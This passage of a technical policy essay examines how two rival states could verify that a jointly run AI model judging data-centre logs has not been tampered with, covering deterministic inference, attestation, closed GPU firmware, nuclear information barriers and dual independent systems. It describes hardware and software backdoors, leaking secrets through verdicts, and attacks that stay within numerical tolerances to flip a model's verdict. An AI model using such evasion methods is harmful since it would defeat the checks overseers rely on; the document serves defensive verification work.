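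The following protocol combines these methods. It is a proposal inferred from the research, and no pair of states is known to have used it.

1. Before seeing the update, the delegates agree on the list of verdicts, the number of prompts, the thresholds and the rule for stopping.
2. Each state installs the update on its own test machine, with the same binaries, compiled kernels and settings that will be used in operation.
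3. Both states rerun a shared set of prompts and compare the logits bit for bit.
4. Each state runs its own secret set of prompts and compares the verdicts with those of the old version.
5. Each state searches for changed verdicts in borderline cases.
6. The delegates investigate every difference that the agreed thresholds do not allow, and keep the old version until they can explain it.

The shared set in step 3 should include prompts of every length the model accepts, because length affects which kernels run. It should also include extreme values, unusual settings and repeated runs with different inputs, where the PyTorch bugs tended to appear. If an update should not affect the arithmetic, a single changed bit is enough to stop the update. If every bit matches, the later steps should find nothing either, but they are still worth running on a smaller scale because they use prompts the other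 state has not seen.

Keeping test prompts secret prevents a state from tailoring an update to them. But a state could falsely claim that its secret prompts had failed and refuse to show them. Each state should therefore give the other a hash of its prompt set before the update arrives, with random text added to the set before hashing so that nobody can guess the contents. A state that reports a failure must then reveal the prompt and show that it belonged to the set. With deterministic inference, the other state can run the same prompt and should get the same changed verdict. The revealed prompt joins the shared set, and its owner writes a new one.

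To create borderline cases, each state can start with old logs on which the top two verdicts had similar scores, then change details that should not matter, such as the name of a building or the order of two unrelated entries. Chen and colleagues' search adjusts an image gradually, which is harder with text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. But the delegates have the weights, so they can use the model's internal calculations to choose which changes to try.

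The thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. For example, the states might allow no changed verdicts in cases that both have already settled, and changed verdicts in fewer than 1 in 10,000 new logs. They might also apply that second limit separately to violations. For borderline cases, they might allow no more changed verdicts than a harmless change of rounding causes. An inconclusive result should lead to more tests rather than being treated as a pass.

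Both states should be able to test any explanation for a difference. Suppose the delegates believe that a new kernel changed the output because it adds the numbers in a different order. They can write a simple, slow program that adds them in the new order and see whether it reproduces the new output bit for bit. If it does, they have explained the whole difference. If some of the difference remains, they can install the parts of the update one at a time until they find the part responsible. Either state could keep the old version running during this work without accusing the other.

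## Drivers, firmware and chips that cannot be rebuilt from source

If the delegates trace a changed verdict to NVIDIA's driver or firmware, they may have to stop there, because NVIDIA does not publish most of the source code. DDC and rebuilding both require source code. Without it, two states can compare hashes to check that they have the same file, but they can't show what the file does.

### Which parts of an NVIDIA system are open

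In May 2022 NVIDIA began publishing source code for part of its Linux driver. The open part consists of five kernel modules, which run in the core of the operating system and are unrelated to GPU kernels. NVIDIA publishes their source with every release and documents how to compile them. GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the open modules, as does Confidential Computing, a set of chip features meant to run a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it.

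Two states could rebuild NVIDIA's open driver modules from source and compare hashes, but they could not rebuild the firmware that does much of the driver's work. NVIDIA explains that the modules depend on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU, which runs firmware that NVIDIA supplies only as a binary. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) reports that this firmware does a good portion of what AMD's and Intel's drivers do in the Linux kernel, where anyone can read the code.

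The libraries that programs use to reach the GPU are also closed. In *Open Source?*, cypherpunks2 (2025), an anonymous commenter on the Linux news site LWN, names libcuda and libcudart among them and sees no sign that NVIDIA would consider opening them. This is a weak source, but Hackaday also reported in 2022 that the CUDA driver was closed.

| Part | Source published? | What two states can do |
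|---|---|---|
| Driver's kernel modules | Yes | Rebuild them and compare hashes |
| CUDA driver and runtime libraries | No | Compare hashes |
| GSP firmware | No | Compare hashes of the file that the driver loads |
| cuBLAS | No | Compare hashes, test it, or write replacement kernels |
| Translator from PTX to machine code | No | Compare hashes and test its output |
| The chip's circuits and built-in start-up code | No | Examine sample chips under a microscope |

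The states could replace cuBLAS with their own matrix kernels, but those kernels would still pass through the closed translator and run under the closed firmware. The states also could not keep a firmware version they had tested while installing a newer kernel module with a security fix, because NVIDIA requires all components of the driver stack to come from the same release.

With Huawei's Ascend chips, the state that distrusts China would be the one worried about the vendor instead. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would open parts of its Ascend software. Delegates might be able to rebuild layers whose NVIDIA equivalents are closed, if the published code is complete and matches the binaries that Huawei ships. Britain's inspectors waited years for Huawei to meet those two conditions with its network equipment. Even complete source code for the software would not show what is in the chip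 itself.

### The dispute over the H20

China has already accused NVIDIA of the kind of tampering that a joint model's delegates would fear. The accusation concerned the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025, then told NVIDIA in July that it would allow sales again.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and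 remote shutdown.

The first reason was true. In May, Senator Tom Cotton and lawmakers from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location. *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, on the Vietnamese trade site dientuungdung.vn, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a backer of the initiative, thought many existing chips, including NVIDIA's, already had the technology.

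Foster could have been right even if the chips had no backdoor. Scher and Thiergart describe a location check in which servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a private key to show that no other device is answering in its place. Any chip with such a key, a network connection and suitable software could in principle take part.

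In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, went further and claimed that the H20 could be shut down remotely through hardware backdoors. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors and said cybersecurity was critically important to it, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

Neither side appears to have published technical evidence. The regulator's statement does not mention a test, code or a circuit, and any documents NVIDIA may have submitted do not seem to be public. Outsiders could not check the company's denial because the firmware is closed. If two governments had been running a joint model on H20s that summer, one could have suspended it over an allegation too vague to test, and the other would have had only NVIDIA's denial to offer in response.

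Since then the two governments have argued more about sales. In December 2025 President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for a share of the revenue. Beijing was slow to let Chinese companies buy it, and the first shipments took more than eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. China has since lifted its import ban, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is selling only small amounts. The US requires the chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, to pass through its territory so that it can collect a 25% tariff. No one has reported tampering on this route, but sending the chips through the US would do little to reassure a state that already suspected it.

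NVIDIA has also confirmed that it is working on a tool to locate its chips, but it had not released the tool when Tom's Hardware published *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* in 2026. The Israeli security company Lava had found 32 of the banned chips through an NVIDIA program that operators install to monitor their own servers. Outsiders can often reach this program over the internet, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, but it needed no backdoor to learn something their owner presumably wanted to hide.

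### What attestation proves

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it has loaded. It could help state B to find out whether operators in state A have quietly installed different firmware. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. During manufacture, the vendor gives each chip a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The vendor signs the certificate with its own root key.
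2. When the machine starts, a small program built into the chip hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on.
3. The chip combines the hashes into a single measurement.
4. A delegate sends the chip a new random number.
5. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
6. The delegate checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with a reference value for the approved files.

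If H is the hash function and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the pieces of firmware, the measurement builds up as follows:

m₁ = H(f₁)

m₂ = H(m₁, f₂)

m₃ = H(m₂, f₃)

A change to any piece changes m₃, so the delegate has to compare only one value.

A correct reply shows that the approved files were loaded, provided the chip and its key are genuine. It does not show what closed firmware does, or that the same firmware is still running an hour later. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that would reveal a swap, or surprise queries that the chip must answer before anyone has time to change the software.

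The first code a chip runs at start-up has to report its own hash. Baker and colleagues compare this to Thompson's compiler, because malicious firmware could report the hash of the clean version. They suggest that inspectors may need to take some chips apart and read the memory that holds the start-up code.

Rival states would also have to trust the root key. If the vendor is based in A, A's government could secretly order it to certify a key that is not in any chip. An ordinary computer holding that key could return the expected replies on behalf of a GPU running altered firmware, and B could not detect the substitution from the signatures. No such order is known. Stealing a key from a real chip would have a similar effect, and Scher and Thiergart call such theft the main security issue for location checks. Researchers with physical access to commercial devices have broken such protections.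 Baker and colleagues list failures of secure boot, which is supposed to let only approved software start, at companies including Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA.

The vendor normally decides which firmware a chip will accept. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer this power to someone else by revoking the vendor's keys. The two states could extend the idea by requiring both their signatures, so that neither state nor the vendor could install firmware alone. They would still have to trust the built-in start-up code to enforce the rule, and on many chips nobody can change that code after manufacture.

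### Asking the vendor to open its source

The states could ask NVIDIA to let inspectors from both sides read its source code on its premises, much as Huawei did in Britain, and build the binaries there.

Baker and colleagues extend this approach to the whole software stack of a verification system and the hardware beneath it. For every layer, someone has to disclose the design, confirm that the real component matches it, search it for weaknesses and fix or avoid what they find. For most software, secure boot and a trusted compiler can show that the component matches the design. For hardware, inspectors have to examine chips under a microscope or watch them being made. Baker and colleagues warn that all this may be slow and expensive and may require companies to reveal valuable designs. They add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading chips, so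 disclosure might do companies less harm than it seems.

They are more hopeful about the operating system. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. A hypervisor, which keeps the systems running on one machine apart, can have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert they interviewed thought a small open-source hypervisor would be good enough even for high-stakes uses, after extensive auditing. The operating system above it could leave out most drivers and the graphical interface, since it would have only one job. It might even be small enough for a formal proof, like the one published in 2009 for seL4, a general-purpose operating system kernel.

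A small hypervisor could stop a malicious GPU driver from reading the rest of the machine's memory, but the GPU could still give a wrong answer, because it has to handle the weights and logs to do its work. The closed firmware would still need inspection. NVIDIA has less reason to allow inspection than Huawei had, because a joint model would need only a few NVIDIA GPUs. The US government might also forbid NVIDIA from showing its source code to a rival state.

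### A frozen driver on an isolated machine

It would take less work to choose one driver release, record the hashes of all its files and run it on a guarded machine with no network connection. A vendor could not then push an update to the machine, and nobody outside could shut it down remotely or query its monitoring software.

Isolation would not stop a backdoor triggered by something in the input. The inspected state writes the logs, so it could put the trigger in one of them, and the delegates would then load it onto the isolated machine.

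The frozen driver would also keep its bugs. The delegates would need a stock of spare GPUs from the same generation, because a later generation may not work with the old driver. Someone would have to make surprise attestation queries on site, because making them over a network would be impossible.

Future chips may be harder to isolate. Baker and colleagues discuss offline licensing, in which a chip limits its own functions unless it regularly receives permission to run fully. If governments adopted this, an isolated chip would stop working properly unless delegates brought it new licences. Two states that wanted an isolated machine might therefore prefer to buy and store their GPUs before such a rule took effect.

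### Red and green lights

Nuclear arms control faces a similar problem. If a state declares that a sealed container holds a warhead, radiation measurements could confirm this, but they would also reveal how the warhead is built. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve the problem with an information barrier, a system that takes the measurements, keeps them hidden and displays only whether the item passed.

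The state that owns the warhead (the host) must know that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must know that the result is true and that the host has not hidden a switch in the instrument. The host usually supplies the instrument because the instrument has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's facility. The physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton University (2019) that someone who owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the surroundings can make "a machine that always gives you a green light".

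When a joint model reads one state's logs, that state is the host and its rival is the inspector. These roles reverse when the model reads the other state's logs. The host would probably want only the verdict to leave the machine. With three possible verdicts, each can carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of hidden information. Even if malicious firmware chose every verdict to leak secrets, 3,000 verdicts a year could carry fewer than 600 bytes. A written report on every log could carry far more.

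The United States and Russia got as far as jointly testing AVNG, a system with an information barrier that measured plutonium in sealed canisters. The two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency shared the initial design, the US paid for the final system, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov built it, according to Smith, in *AVNG*. Red or green lights showed whether the canister contained plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

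*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) describes three days of tests in June 2009. The American observers never entered the secure area. They sat in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To make sure the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and chose which plutonium sample came next.

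The system showed the correct lights for every sample, including an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It shut down as designed when the operators opened a door during a secret measurement or cut the power. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that an earlier American system had a similar safeguard, and that Russian visitors to its demonstration chose a sample for a repeat measurement.

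AVNG had an open mode, which showed the full measurements of unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. A rigged instrument could have given correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* how the designers guarded against this. One computer took the measurements, and another controlled the mode and the display. Information could pass only from the first computer to the second, so the first received no information about which mode the system was in.

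The two states could borrow this idea. A small separate computer could hold the test cases and the real logs, pass them to the GPU machine in random order without labelling the tests, and display the verdicts. The delegates would still have to write realistic tests, because malicious firmware might recognise an artificial log from its contents.

Thron and colleagues expected confidence to build up from many partial checks and did not claim that these measures gave the inspectors certainty. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design an instrument together but that it takes a lot of work. Although the two sides met twice a year and spoke every month in the early years, he thought they should have communicated more. The project took so long that many of the original staff left, partly because of decisions about budgets and policy. It also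 had a narrow task with three agreed questions, and a language model that reads data-centre logs is much harder to specify.

### A 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that nobody had yet demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Earlier prototypes had used 386 and 486 processors, a version of Windows XP, and programmable chips with closed firmware. Judging by its title, *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) presented joint work by Russian and American laboratories on a simpler component.

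Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip at high resolution, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser think it may be the best understood microprocessor at the circuit level.

They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. It has so little computing power that hiding a useful backdoor in it would be extremely difficult. And a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Wheeler's suggestion of checking a compiler with an older one relies on the same reasoning.

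The prototype counts gamma rays and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. It then compares the counts from the inspected item, M₁ to M₁₂, with those from an item already known to be genuine, T₁ to T₁₂:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A large χ² means the two items differ. The host and the inspector would have to negotiate how large a χ² to accept, because genuine warheads also vary a little. A measurement uses 262,144 gamma rays and takes two to three minutes. The program is about 4,000 bytes long.

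The valid test item was a weak laboratory source of cobalt-60, and the invalid one had a little caesium-137 added. Each was measured 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. The tests show that the old computer is powerful enough, but they did not involve real warheads or a real dispute, so they do not show that two governments would accept it.

A host could also fake an old chip by putting modern circuits inside a package marked 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to detect this, such as X-ray microscopy or proof of a chip's age. The prototype also needed two new circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to turn its signals into numbers. The cards' designs are public, but both states would have to check the finished cards.

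### From 4,237 transistors to 80 billion

A 6502 could not run a language model. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the 6502 in an Apple IIe runs at about a million steps a second. Even at one operation per step, which is much faster than the chip could manage, a token would take more than four hours and a 1,000-token answer about six months. The weights would also need many thousands of times more memory than the machine has.

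The gap is just as large for inspection. A data-centre GPU can have about 80 billion transistors, 19 million times as many as a 6502. Someone who checked one transistor per second would finish the 6502 in 71 minutes and the GPU in about 2,500 years. Computers can compare photographs of circuits much faster, and a GPU consists largely of repeated blocks, but no person could understand the whole chip as Kütt and Glaser's readers can understand the 6502.

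Simple hardware could still do smaller jobs around the GPU, such as choosing the test cases and displaying the verdicts. If the arithmetic is deterministic and two machines get different results, it could also recompute the first sum on which they differ. An Apple IIe could add up a few thousand products within minutes.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a small guard processor that both sides trust. The states could start from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or design the processor together from scratch. Aarne and Petrie favour having each side justify every design choice to the other, because subtle weaknesses are hard to find afterwards. They note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A guard processor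 could limit what enters and leaves the GPU, but it could check whether the GPU had multiplied two matrices correctly only by repeating the work.

The two states could also use older GPUs, as long as these were fast enough for a few thousand logs a year. A GPU made before anyone proposed a joint model could not contain a backdoor written for that model. The delegates would have to use firmware from the same period, because the vendor could add a new backdoor in an update. The GPU might still have a general backdoor, such as a remote shutdown function, and its firmware would be as closed as a newer one's.

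### Taking some of the chips apart

Inspectors can learn about hardware they can't fully understand by destroying some of it. In warhead verification, the host can supply several identical instruments. The inspector picks one at random to make the measurement and takes others away to examine, so a host that tampered with only some of them would risk discovery. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, covers this technique.

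Laboratories inspect a GPU by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, with details nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by examining a different layer on each of many copies of the chip, or by examining only the parts that matter for security.

Aarne and Petrie calculate the chance that such sampling would catch a compromised device in mass production. If inspectors examine a random share p of all devices and n of all devices are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If they examine one device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance is 63%.

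A joint model needs far fewer chips, and an attacker might need to compromise only one, so the delegates would have to destroy a much larger share. Suppose they buy 100 GPUs and take apart a random sample. The figures in the table hold only if the examination always recognises a compromised chip.

| Compromised chips among the 100 | Chance of catching one if 10 are destroyed | If 50 are destroyed |
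|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 97% |
| 20 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Destroying 50 chips would cost $1.5 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. Two governments could easily afford that, though the microscopy and the people to interpret it would cost more. They could also buy the chips through ordinary dealers in several countries, so a supplier would not know which ones to compromise. After the draw, both delegations would need to keep the remaining chips under seal, or someone could replace them.

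The photographs would show whether the chips match one another. The delegates could check the chips against NVIDIA's design only if the company disclosed it, and they would then have to check the design itself for backdoors. A backdoor that NVIDIA had built into every chip of the same type would not show up in any comparison among them. To catch it by comparing answers, the states would need a chip from a different maker.

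## Running the model on two separately built systems

If two states can get chips from different makers, they could each run the same weights on hardware and software of their own choice instead of trying to agree on one software stack. An answer would count only if both systems gave it, so a backdoor in state A's driver or chip could change the accepted answer only if state B's system made the same change.

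Engineers have long used this arrangement in safety-critical machines. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two cases. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. In both cases, one organisation chose both programs and was guarding against honest mistakes.

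The procedure below adapts this idea to a joint model. It draws on research into checking work done by rented computers. No pair of states appears to have tried it.

1. The states write a specification that fixes every operation, the order of every sum, the rounding, the splitting of text into tokens and the rule for choosing the next token.
2. Each state builds its own system from the specification.
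3. Both systems run the same test inputs, and the states compare hashes of the results after every operation.
4. For each real log, both systems compute an answer and keep a hash of every intermediate result. Each state combines these into a single hash and hands it over before it sees the other's answer.
5. If the two hashes match, the answer counts.
6. If they differ, both systems run the log again, in case a chip made a passing error. If they still differ, the states search for the operation where the difference began.

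The exchange in step 4 stops a state from copying the other's answer or changing its own record later. For step 3, the states could use the method Cooper and colleagues used to compare three generations of GPU. Each machine generated the same inputs from a shared random seed and hashed its own results, so the machines did not have to send each other large files.

The specification has to be far more exact than an ordinary software manual, because deterministic inference on two different chips leaves implementers no choices. It must even define functions such as the exponential, which different libraries round differently. Both systems share the specification, so a mistake in it would appear in both. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which two specifications were written independently in a formal language and checked mathematically for agreement. Each state could write its own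 draft in the same way.

### Finding the operation on which they differ

Arun and colleagues designed their dispute procedure for a customer who gives the same job to several companies and trusts none of them. With this method, called refereed delegation, the customer gets the correct result as long as at least one company is honest. An older version uses a simple search.

Suppose an answer takes a million operations, and the two systems started from the same input but ended with different results. The states compare the systems' hashes after operation 500,000. If the hashes match, the difference arose later, so the states search the second half; otherwise, they search the first. Each round halves the range, and since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough. The search ends at an operation that both systems began with the same numbers but finished with different ones, so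 at least one system computed it wrongly.

Arun and colleagues found it more practical to send many hashes at once. If each round divides the range into 100 parts, three rounds are enough for a million operations.

A million operations is a realistic figure. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, worked with models that perform 1,000 to 5,000 operations per run. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes one to five million operations, which would take 20 to 23 rounds of halving to search.

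Each system's record of the disputed operation contains its type and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the types differ, the states check the specification. If the inputs differ, they look for the hash that matches the approved weights or an earlier result that both accepted. Someone has to repeat the operation only if the types and inputs match but the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

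They leave this last step to a neutral referee, but the states could do it themselves by continuing the search inside the operation. Both sides need only one number on which their outputs differ. In a matrix multiplication, that number is a sum of products, and another 12 rounds would narrow a sum of 4,096 products to one multiplication and one addition. The delegates could work these out on paper in front of each other. The specification allows only one correct result, so the losing state could not claim that the answer was open to interpretation.

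### Accepting answers that nearly match

The two states may not be able to get identical results from their chips, down to the last bit, especially since nobody has shown that the available methods work on Huawei's. In that case, they could accept small differences in the results.

In a method from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, B does not write its own answer. It feeds A's finished text into its own system and checks, at each position, which token it would have chosen. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, B computes

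δ = (B's score for its own choice) − (B's score for A's token)

When both systems pick the same token, δ is zero. It is small if B's system scored A's token almost as high as its own, and large if B's system would hardly ever choose A's token. If the model picks tokens partly at random, both systems use the same random numbers, so the comparison still works.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. Honest systems chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When a system secretly used weights reduced to four bits, 300 tokens were enough to detect it almost perfectly at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detecting smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A variant that compares compressed internal values instead of tokens detected the four-bit weights from two tokens.

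The method worked less well when the two systems differed. For one model, the differences between two types of NVIDIA GPU hid the smallest faults until the researchers gave more weight to rare large gaps. Running that model on another program, with the same weights, changed the scores about as much as one of the deliberate faults, which stored some intermediate values in eight bits instead of 16. The researchers left those runs out of their main set of honest ones. Two national systems would probably differ even more. The method also averages over many tokens, so it could show that A's system had a general fault but not whether a particular verdict was right.

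Yao and colleagues instead set a tolerance for each operation. They measured how much the operation's result varied across four models of NVIDIA GPU and allowed three times the largest difference. If two results disagree, the parties search for the first operation outside its limits. This search took 11 to 13 rounds. The system raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

### What an attacker can do within the tolerance

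To test their tolerances, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looked for small changes to a model's intermediate results. The changes had to make the model choose a different token while every operation stayed within its tolerance. None of the 1,250 attempts succeeded against the measured tolerances. Against looser tolerances calculated from the rules of rounding, up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model.

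The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the program had to promote tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary, and even the closest group typically scored about 18 points below the model's own choice. The failed attacks on that group still narrowed the gap by about two points on average. The scores are logarithmic, so two points change the ratio of two probabilities by a factor of more than seven. If the same attack moved the scores of two verdicts that far, "consistent" at 12% could overtake "inconsistent" at 88%. Yao and colleagues did not test this, but two states should before relying on such limits.

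Lower precision makes tampering harder to detect. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), harmful changes are often no larger than the normal rounding error of BF16, so no threshold can catch them without many false alarms. The paper recommends at least 32 bits. The states should compare intermediate results as well as final scores, because the attacks in *TensorCommitments* (2026) keep the model's last layer almost unchanged, although the tampering may be larger in the layer where it starts. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats any change within its error budget as rounding noise and does not try to detect it.

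A tolerance can also leave a dispute unresolved, because A's system may output "consistent" and B's "inconsistent" while every operation in both stays within its limits. Yao and colleagues send hard cases to a committee with an honest majority, which two rival states can't assemble. The states could instead record the verdict as "unclear" and have people examine the log. They could reduce the number of these cases by recomputing the final scores in 32 bits whenever the top two are close. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), this raised the share of outputs that matched exactly across number formats by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and GPU.

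### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The case for two systems depends on them rarely making the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

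Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

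Some of the shared faults came from arithmetic. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but a computer's rounding can make the cosines of two slightly different angles look equal. Knight and Leveson had made this more likely by giving all the students a function that compared numbers with limited precision. They did so because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier project. Two states that adopt a shared tolerance could create a shared fault in the same way.

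Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so using people from different places did not prevent shared failures. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other software.

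Two states could not establish by testing that their systems' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is very high. Suppose each system gives a wrong verdict on one log in 30,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one log in 900 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the states would need to test about 2.7 billion logs without a joint error, which would take 1,700 years at 20 seconds per log.

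DDC also compares the output of two separately written programs, but Wheeler argues that DDC doesn't need them to fail independently, because the only input that matters is the compiler's source and nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by accident. He accepts that the experiment applies if ordinary bugs make both compilers mistranslate that source in the same way, but he expects this to be rare in mature compilers, which are usually tested on their own source.

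Wheeler's point about sabotage also applies to a joint model run on two systems, because an attacker would have to reach both to plant the same backdoor in them. His point about the single input does not apply, because the joint model would process thousands of different logs. The states should therefore expect both systems to make the same accidental error on some logs.

They can reduce the danger by comparing all the scores bit for bit, not just the verdicts. Two unrelated faults could easily lead to the same wrong verdict, because there are only three, but they would hardly ever produce the same wrong scores, so the hashes would differ. A mistake that both teams make in exactly the same way, like the one with the cosines, could still go undetected.

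### Code that both systems would share

Two teams that never communicate may still download the same code. The table lists the most likely overlaps and what the states could do about them. These suggestions are inferences, and nobody has published a comparison of two national stacks for this purpose.

| Shared part | Why both systems may contain it | How to separate the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The states agreed to use the same file | Not possible, so a backdoor in the weights affects both |
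| Specification | Both systems follow it | Write two drafts and compare them |
| PyTorch | It is the usual framework | One state writes a small program for this model alone |
| Linux | Most AI servers run it | One state uses a different operating system |
| LLVM | Clang, the Rust compiler and many model compilers rely on it | One state builds its system with GCC |
| Published kernels | Teams copy good code and methods from each other | One state writes its kernels from the specification |

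The last overlap can be hard to see. vLLM and SGLang are separate programs, but according to *LLM-42* (2026), both adopted the same published approach to deterministic inference. vLLM also runs on both Huawei and NVIDIA chips, so two states could buy rival hardware and still run much of the same code. A backdoor in that code, like the one in XZ Utils, could make both systems give the same false verdict with matching hashes.

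The states should therefore exchange lists of the outside software they use, even if they keep their own code secret. They would have to jointly review any software that appears on both lists, as they would for a single stack.

Writing a second version of everything used to be too expensive for most projects, since each version cost about as much as the first. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if both states used the same language model to write their code, both versions might contain the same mistakes.

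### Cost, speed and stalling

Running everything twice at least doubles the computing time. Reproducible arithmetic also roughly doubled the running time of the eight-billion-parameter model that Arun and colleagues tested, so the two together would take about four times as long. A verifier that spends 20 seconds on each of 3,000 logs a year needs about 17 hours of machine time, and four times that is under three days. The salaries of two teams would cost far more than the computing. In return, neither state has to inspect the other's driver or firmware, and each can fix its own software without asking the other, as long as the outputs still match.

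A mathematical proof that one system had computed the answer correctly would make the second system unnecessary, but such proofs are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model, or about a month for a 1,000-token answer.

The two systems together can run only as fast as the slower one. If A's chips are four times as fast as B's, an answer that takes A 20 seconds takes B 80. B can recover much of this time by checking A's finished text instead of generating its own, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. The scores must then be identical whether the model is processing text or generating it, which some deterministic modes do not guarantee. If B's chips have too little memory for the model, the states would have to choose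 a smaller one, so the weaker side's hardware could limit how capable the joint model is.

B's machine also has to read A's secret logs, so the two systems would probably have to be in the same guarded building in A, and B could never take its machine home. A dispute would reveal little, because the states exchange only hashes until the last step, when they exchange a few numbers.

Either state can stop the process by changing a single bit in its own system, because a mismatch means there is no verdict. A might do this when one of its logs shows a violation. If the arithmetic is exact, the search will show that A's system made the error, though A can still blame a broken chip. A could also stop answering. Yao and colleagues deal with this by setting a deadline for every round, and a party that misses one loses that round. Both sides also pay a deposit, which the loser forfeits. States could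 easily adopt the deadlines, but they would need someone they both trust to hold the deposits.

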